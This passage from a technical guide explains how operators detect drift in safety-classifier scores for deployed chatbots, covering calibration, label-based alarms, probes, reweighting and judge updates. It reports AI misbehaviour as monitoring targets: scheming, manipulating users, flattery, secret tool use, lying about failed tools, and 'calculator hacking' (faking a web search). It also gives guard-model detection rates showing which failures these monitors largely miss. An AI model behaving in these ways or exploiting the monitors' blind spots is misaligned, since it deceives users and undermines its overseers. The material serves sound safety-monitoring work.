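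For labeling, Wu and Resnick chose about 1,150 comments per platform from an earlier period, August 2021. They used the scores to guide the selection, with a method loosely based on Neyman allocation. For each comment, five crowdworkers in the United States judged whether it was toxic, and the majority decided the label. Workers had to pass a test first, and each could label at most 100 comments.

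The resulting calibration curves showed that Perspective's scores were too high to use as probabilities. The workers called fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 toxic. The curves also differed by platform, with YouTube comments more likely to be toxic than Reddit or Twitter/X comments with the same score.

Wu and Resnick estimate that 7.75% of comments on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 12.93% on YouTube were toxic. The choice of assumption affected the results much more than sampling error, which was fairly small. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X had more toxic comments than Reddit if the calibration curve was stable, but fewer if the class-conditional distributions were stable. These assumptions can't be tested with the 2021 labels.

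### When the classifier changes

In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective API had started returning much lower scores for many comments. Averaging the raw scores would have made toxicity appear to fall sharply on all three platforms that month.

They treated the old and new versions as two classifiers and fitted a calibration curve for each, using the same labelled comments from August 2021. For example, if comments that used to score 0.8 now score 0.6, and workers called 40% of them toxic, the new curve should give 40% at a score of 0.6. The labels still apply because the comments haven't changed. An operator that has kept its labelled texts can do the same after any classifier update without paying for new labels.

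With the new curve, the estimates changed little in the following weeks, rising slightly on Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly on Twitter/X. Estimates based on stable class-conditional distributions dropped sharply. A sudden, lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms at that time is unlikely, so Wu and Resnick treat the sharp drop as a reason to prefer the calibration curve.

This is reasonable but not very strong evidence. The calibration-curve method dampens changes in general, so it would probably have produced a smoother line even if toxicity had really changed. New labels from June 2022 would have been a better test.

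### Labelling a new sample every day

The image-sharing company Pinterest avoids both assumptions by labelling a new sample each day. Its system measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content, so widely seen content counts for more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and the estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. If the classifier gets worse at identifying risky content, the estimate becomes noisier but isn't biased.

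A language model assigns the labels, following a policy prompt that experts have reviewed. This cut labelling costs more than tenfold compared with human review. But, as with Anthropic's self-assessment, a small false-positive rate can have a large effect when violations are rare. If the labeller correctly identifies a share r of harmful items and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured prevalence is:

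measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With a true prevalence of 0.72%, r = 90% and f = 0.5%, the result is 1.14%. The operator can correct it by solving for θ:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

This is the same formula as the earlier estimate from the violation rate, so the operator has to keep the labeller's error rates current by checking them regularly against human labels. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure, but Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting it once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also treat sudden rises as suspect until experts have reviewed the items that most influence the estimate.

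Having people label outputs every day is expensive when the harm is rare. Detecting the rise from 0.72% to 0.99% at the 5% significance level with 80% power would take about 17,000 labels of randomly chosen outputs in each period. With Neyman allocation, it would take about 3,500.

### Raising an alarm from labels

An operator who labels a continuous stream of outputs can raise an alarm when the rate of harmful outputs rises, rather than when the scores change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test for this that tracks a model's *risk*, or average loss. If the loss is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, a chatbot's risk is its rate of harmful outputs.

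Before monitoring starts, the operator labels a sample from the reference period and calculates an upper confidence limit, U, on its risk. After each new label or batch of labels, the operator updates a lower limit, L, on the average risk since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm when:

L > U + tolerance

As in the betting tests described earlier, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level no matter how often the operator checks. This holds for any change in traffic, as long as the labelled outputs are representative and independent.

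In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the images with shifted digits consistently caused an alarm. Blurred images and images with a zigzag drawn across them looked worse to people but harmed the classifier's performance much less. A monitor that reacted to any change could have raised an alarm for all three.

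Increases in rare harms are harder to detect. With 1,000 labels, the simplest 95% upper limit on the reference risk is 3.9 percentage points above the estimate, more than five times the prevalence in the example. Limits that account for the labels' low variance are much tighter, but the operator would still need many labels to detect an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point. The average since monitoring began also responds slowly to a late change. If the prevalence is 0.72% for a year and then doubles for a month, the average rises only to about 0.77%.

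### Combining a few labels with many scores

Labels are expensive, but an operator may have millions of scores. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the label-based test to use both. An automated predictor estimates the loss on many unlabelled examples, and the few labelled examples reveal how wrong the predictor is on average:

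estimated risk = η × (mean prediction, unlabelled) + mean of (label − η × prediction), labelled

The multiplier η sets how much the estimate relies on the predictor. With η = 0, the formula uses only the labels.

For safety scores, the old calibration curve could serve as the predictor. Suppose it estimates that 0.99% of a million current outputs are harmful, and reviewers label a random 2,000 of them. In that sample, the curve predicts 1.05% but the reviewers find 1.30%. The curve is therefore 0.25 percentage points too low on the sample, and with η = 1 the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 1.24%. The old curve no longer has to be right, because the new labels correct its average error.

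The gain in precision depends on the predictor. If the curve in the example is accurate, an estimate from 2,000 random labels alone has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, and adding the million scores reduces it only to 0.19. Using the scores to choose which 2,000 outputs to label would reduce it to 0.10. When harm is rare and the classifier misses much of it, scores are more useful for choosing which outputs to review than for predicting the labels of unreviewed ones.

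Zhang and colleagues' results also show a modest gain. At each step, their monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a production system.

| Task | Step when the risk passed the limit | Alarm from labels alone | Alarm from labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
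| Harder questions for a language model | 280 | 530 | 500 |

A third method, which used no labels during monitoring, raised no alarm in the image experiment. On the question-answering task, the combined method raised the alarm sooner with a stronger predictor, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a much smaller model. These averages come from a version that adjusts η using earlier data. The adjustment helped most with weaker predictors.

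A poor predictor doesn't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, but it can delay an alarm. The estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, so the confidence limits have to allow for a wider range. In both experiments the monitored models also made frequent mistakes. At a prevalence of 0.72% and one random label per step, the labels would include a harmful output only about once every 140 steps.

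### Estimating whether a verdict is wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification* applies linear probes to the safety classifier's activations to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. It uses one probe for outputs the classifier called safe and another for those it called unsafe, because errors in the first group are always missed harms and errors in the second are always false alarms.

The operator can average these probabilities to get an error rate for each verdict, then convert those rates into a prevalence. In the five-bin example, with a threshold of 0.9, the share of harmful outputs among the 998,000 that passed rises from 0.56% to 0.83%. Probes could reveal this rise even though the violation count stayed at 2,000.

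The averages are reliable only while the probes remain calibrated to current traffic, which is the stable-calibration assumption applied to the classifier's activations instead of its score. The activations contain more information than the score. On one dataset, probes given the activations caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 had passed, while probes given only the score caught 22%. Many of the missed items had confident "safe" scores, so their scores did not distinguish them from harmless text.

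To test the method as a monitor, the researchers added items from one of ten new categories of harm, such as disinformation or fraud, to ordinary traffic. The new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor counted the verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct fell below each of two fixed levels, 0.5 and 0.95.

| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median share of new items at the alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams |
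|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The probes raised the alarm roughly 1,200 items earlier, but with far more false alarms. For detection alone, the KS test looks at least as good, and it doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. The probes are more useful after an alarm, because the operator can retrain them on new labels without changing the classifier. Retraining with up to 1,500 labels per campaign restored performance to within 5 percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. The median number of labels used was 600.

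Those labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% to 93% of items. An error rate of about 7% would be far too high for estimating the rate of a harm that occurs in less than 1% of outputs.

The researchers also ran campaigns one after another, adding each successfully handled campaign to the reference traffic. Two later campaigns, one of fraud and one of material harm, raised no alarm. Since only an alarm prompted labelling, nobody could tell whether those campaigns had been harmless or the monitor had missed them. An operator can avoid this by labelling a small random sample on a fixed schedule, regardless of alarms.

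## Why a score distribution moves, and what it can miss

Scores depend on users' prompts, the model that answers them, and the classifier that scores the answers. A change in any of these can raise the violation count, and each calls for a different response. To find the cause, the operator changes one and holds the other two fixed.

| Possible cause | Test | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Compare current outputs with the same outputs reweighted to the old input mix | Model and classifier |
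| Model | Run a fixed set of prompts through the old and current models | Prompts and classifier |
| Classifier | Score archived outputs with the old and new classifiers | Prompts and model |

### A change in the input mix

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's prompts are about sensitive subjects such as drugs or weapons. Of the outputs to these prompts, 10% score above 0.5, compared with 0.2% of all other outputs. The overall share above 0.5 is then 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.40%.

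If sensitive prompts rise to 4% of traffic, the share becomes 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 0.2%, or about 0.59%. That is an increase of about half, although the chatbot answers each kind of prompt as before. The rise still matters because users are now getting twice as many high-scoring outputs on sensitive subjects, but the operator would waste time looking for a fault in the model.

To test for this, the operator gives each current output to a sensitive prompt a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and every other output a weight of 98/96 ≈ 1.02. The weighted share of outputs scoring above 0.5 returns to 0.40%, so the change in input mix explains the whole rise. The operator can also apply these weights to the full distribution and when computing any of the distances described earlier.

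Often the rates within groups change too. Let w be a group's old share of traffic and r its old rate of scores above the threshold, and let w′ and r′ be the new values. The change in the overall rate is:

change = Σ (w′ − w) × r + Σ w′ × (r′ − r)

The first sum is the mix part and the second is the within-group part. If the rate for sensitive prompts also rises from 10% to 12%, the overall rate reaches 0.672%, an increase of 0.276 percentage points. The mix part accounts for 0.196 points and the within-group part for 0.080. Using the new rates in the mix part and the old shares in the within-group part changes these figures to 0.236 and 0.040, so the operator should use the same version each time.

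Reweighting corrects only for the groups the operator has defined. If users who ask about drugs move from questions about side effects to questions about synthesis, the share of sensitive prompts stays the same and the change appears in the within-group part. Reweighting also can't handle a group with no outputs in one of the periods, and it gives noisy results for a group that has shrunk a lot. If a language falls from 20% of traffic to 1%, each of its outputs counts 20 times.

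### Rerunning fixed prompts

To test the model, the operator saves a sample of prompts, each with its preceding conversation, and runs them through the old and current versions. Richter and colleagues used identical prompts in their betting test for the same reason. If the old version is no longer available, the operator can use its saved replies, as long as the current classifier scores both sets of replies.

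*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour. The company takes conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases.

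The test has to reproduce the conditions of the live service. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own users. Any difference from live GPT-5.4 traffic had to come from the test environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, from using an earlier model's prompts. An operator should therefore start by rerunning the current model on current prompts and checking that the scores match those from live traffic.

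An operator who can't keep users' prompts can use public ones. OpenAI reran roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat through five of its models. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Forecast accuracy matters less when the operator only wants to know whether the model has changed. But if the prompt set contains none of the requests that the new model handles badly, the test won't detect those failures.

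Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a language model should answer or pass a request on, proposes measuring the share of prompts in a fixed set whose type of outcome changed, for example from a refusal to an answer. Suppose a new model answers 50 of 10,000 prompts that the old one refused, and refuses 50 that the old one answered. The number of refusals is the same, but the outcome changed for 1% of prompts. Some of these changes may be chance, so the operator should also run the old model twice and compare the results. The measure doesn't detect changes in what an answer says, so it can't replace the scores.

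### Rescoring archived outputs

If a new classifier scores the same archived texts differently, the difference can only come from the classifier, as it did when Perspective API changed in 2022. Recent studies of language models used as judges, which grade texts much as a guard model does, show that these differences can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version updates on the same exam essays. The average mark shifted by 45 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and by 133 points in the opposite direction between 4.5 and 4.6.

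Changing the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded prompts and found that the measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. The paper doesn't establish which wording was most accurate.

The mean score isn't enough to judge an update. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three kinds of change, each with a different remedy.

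| Change | What rescoring shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores move up or down together, and their order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Order | Texts swap places | Rescore the old texts |
| Resolution | Many texts get the same score | Don't use the new version |

Researchers had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mainly because its scores shifted by a uniform amount. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model's scores barely separated the proposals, with 93% getting the same score. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and it still distinguished good from bad when scoring code reviews. An operator therefore has to test a new version on the kind of text it will score.

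Zhang and Yang suggest that an audit of about 200 calls can identify what kind of change has occurred. For safety scores, the 200 texts would have to be spread across the whole scale, because a random sample would contain almost nothing above 0.5.

An outside company can update a classifier without telling its customers, so rescoring archived texts continuously is safer. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this with a judge that rated the quality of chatbot answers. After every five new answers, the judge rescored one of 200 fixed answers that people had labelled. One betting test tracked the new answers, and another tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the fixed answers. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the fixed answers, so an alarm on them points to a change in the judge.

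When Li switched to a slightly more lenient judge, the test on the fixed answers detected the change in all 60 runs. With only 50 fixed answers, and one rescored after every 20 new ones, it detected the change in 4 of 60. Slow rescoring can also make a change in the judge look like a change in the chatbot. This happened in 48 of 60 runs on the slower schedule when Li simulated a much harsher judge, because the alarm on new answers came long before the alarm on the fixed ones.

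### Opposite changes in two groups

Suppose a chatbot produces 900,000 outputs in English and 100,000 in Swahili each week. The violation rate in English falls from 0.30% to 0.25%, while the rate in Swahili rises from 0.20% to 0.65%.

| Language | Violations, first week | Violations, second week |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,700 | 2,250 |
| Swahili | 200 | 650 |
| Total | 2,900 | 2,900 |

Violations in Swahili have more than tripled, but the total hasn't changed. If score changes in other parts of the scale also offset each other across languages, the overall distribution would stay the same too.

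A large group can hide a change in a small one even when no opposite change offsets it. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found that commonly used detectors catch a change in a subgroup only when the subgroup makes up a large fraction of the data. In Li's experiments, testing all topics together never detected a mild fall in quality in one topic, but testing each topic separately did.

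Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, describe a way to search many groups automatically. Their software lists every combination of attributes, such as age and sex, that covers at least a minimum share of the training data. It then compares each group's performance in a reference window and the current one. For a group of n items, of which a are errors, the estimated error rate is μ = (a + 1)/(n + 2), with variance ν = μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3). The test statistic is:

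t = |μ_reference − μ_current| / √(ν_reference + ν_current)

Counting errors requires labels, but the formula also works if a is the number of violations. For the Swahili outputs above, t is about 15, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rise. If there were only 1,000 Swahili outputs each week, with 2 violations in the first week and 7 in the second, t would be about 1.5 and the operator couldn't tell the rise from chance.

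Splitting the data therefore leaves fewer outputs in each group and adds tests, each of which can raise a false alarm. The service with 12 harm categories, 20 languages and five products needs 1,200 tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a period below 5%, each test has to use a significance level of 0.05/1,200. Detecting a doubling of violations from 0.2% to 0.4%, with 80% power, then takes about 36,500 outputs per group in each period, compared with 11,700 for a single 5% test. Every output has a score in all 12 categories, so the traffic is divided among 100 pairs of language and product. If these pairs were equally common, the service would need about 3.65 million outputs per period.

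Monitoring each language and each product separately, instead of every pair, reduces the number of tests to 300. If all languages are equally common, the operator could detect a doubling in any one of them from about 630,000 outputs per period. A change confined to one language in one product would be harder to detect, so the operator may want to also monitor a few especially important pairs.

### Separate monitors for separate risks

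Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, run several monitors side by side on a classifier of toxic comments. Each one compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch:

- The text monitor measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences.
- The identity monitors track the rate and average severity of attacks on people's identity, as annotated in the dataset.
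- The uncertainty monitor tracks the average entropy of the scores, −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s), which is highest at a score of 0.5.
- The toxic-risk monitors track the mean score and the share of comments the classifier calls toxic.
- The missed-harm monitor tracks the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier calls harmless.

The system raises an alarm if any monitor passes its own limit. Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on older news-site comments from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on comments from 2017. They then trained another on the Jigsaw collection and tested it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers.

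| Change from the reference batch | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Text distance | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity-attack rate | +0.0325 (alarm) | No annotations |
| Uncertainty | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
| Mean score | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| Share called toxic | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
| Missed harm | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

On Civil Comments, none of the monitors that use only text or scores raised an alarm, even though the share of missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points. The mean score barely moved, so lowering the alarm limit wouldn't have helped. If both batches had the same proportion of toxic comments, wrong flags on harmless comments must also have risen by about 1.1 points, which kept the share the classifier called toxic almost constant. Xin and colleagues didn't compare the full score distributions, which may have differed more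 than the means.

Xin and colleagues usefully show that scores can miss a loss of accuracy, but they don't show how well the system would work in practice. They tested no unchanged batches, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The text limit of 0.30 was also probably too high, because even a switch to a different dataset didn't reach it.

After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 recent comments, most of them chosen because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. Recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues report smaller gains from 800 randomly chosen comments, but their figures for that comparison are inconsistent, because a lower recall on the same test set has to mean more missed toxic comments. On Civil Comments, random selection gave a lower recall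 (85.0%) but also a smaller share of missed toxic comments (5.0%, against 6.1%).

### When the classifier stops working

A classifier that reads the main model's activations, such as the probes described earlier, can become unreliable when that model is updated. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such an update in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier on a model's embeddings of Civil Comments, then added random noise to the embeddings.

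The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than a coin toss. But its average confidence, the larger of the score and 1 minus the score, fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. The noise moved many comments' scores to the wrong side of the scale without bringing them closer to the middle.

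Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as tiny, about 2% of an embedding's length or a rotation of 1°. But their formula adds noise to each of 896 coordinates separately, so its total length is about √896 × 0.02, or 60% of the embedding's length, which corresponds to a rotation of about 31°. They also report a collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding, which is puzzling because that should hardly change the order of the scores. Their experiment is a good reason to test a probe after every model update, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates cause failures this severe.

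The failure would probably also be easier to notice on live traffic. Half the comments in the test set were toxic, so a classifier that scored them at random would still flag about half. If 99% of live outputs were harmless, random scoring would give many of them high scores, and the violation count would jump.

A classifier that starts giving harmful outputs low scores is harder to notice. In the earlier example, about 7,150 of a million outputs were harmful, including 1,600 of the 2,000 above the threshold. If the classifier scored all the harmful ones in the lowest bin, the KS statistic would be only about 0.007. The violation count would fall from 2,000 to 400, which would look like an improvement.

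### Kinds of harm the classifier has never seen

New kinds of harm can get low scores from the start. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents MOOD, a benchmark for this problem. Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to know what would be new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, and tested them on those seven.

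They also tested two anomaly detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is rather than how harmful it is. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words poorly. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from those of ordinary safe conversations, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the anomaly score.

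The table shows the share of bad conversations that a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B flagged when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations scored above it.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm like that in the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
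| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Across the seven new kinds of failure, the guard model averages 31.3% alone and 39.2% with both detectors. Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, which also include the familiar harm in the first row. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

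None of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code scored above the threshold. If such conversations grew from 0% to 5% of traffic, replacing ordinary ones, the violation rate would fall from 1% to 0.95%. The rest of the score distribution might still change, but the operator could not tell from it that the new outputs were harmful.

Anomaly detectors also react to harmless novelty. With Mahalanobis distance added, the system flagged 98.4% of safe conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%. An operator could store the anomaly score beside the safety score and track both distributions. A new kind of text might then trigger an alarm even if its safety scores are low. Feng and colleagues tested single conversations, not changes over time, so it isn't clear how well this would work.

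### From an alarm to human review

After an alarm, reviewers should read some of the highest-scoring new outputs straight away, because a severe failure can't wait for a diagnosis. Meanwhile, the operator can look for the cause, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Look for recording errors, such as failed scorings that the software stored with a default score of 0 or 1, and compare the date of the change with recent updates.
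2. Rescore archived outputs with the current classifier. This comes before the other tests because they rely on its scores.
3. Reweight current outputs to the old input mix.
4. Rerun the fixed prompts through the current model.
5. Compare languages, products and harm categories to find where the change is concentrated.
6. Have people label a sample of outputs from the groups and score ranges that changed.

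Suppose the share of outputs scoring above 0.5 rises from 0.40% to 0.90%, and the tests give the results below. Each row changes one thing from the row above.

| Outputs | Share above 0.5 | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference period, old classifier | 0.40% | |
| Same outputs, new classifier | 0.50% | Classifier |
| Reference prompts, rerun through the current model | 0.61% | Model |
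| Current outputs, reweighted to the old mix | 0.62% | Other changes in the prompts |
| Current outputs | 0.90% | Input mix |

The input mix accounts for 0.28 of the 0.50 points, and the classifier and the model for about 0.1 each. The operator would need about 70,000 outputs in each set to reliably detect a difference as small as 0.50% versus 0.61%, although comparing two replies to the same prompt may reduce this number.

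Reviewers should also read some low-scoring outputs, because a new kind of harm may score low. If that harm makes up 1% of those outputs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it makes up 0.1%, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Reviewers who can't read that many could start with the outputs that an anomaly detector ranks as most unusual, but they should keep some random ones, because the detectors in MOOD missed nearly all the insecure code.
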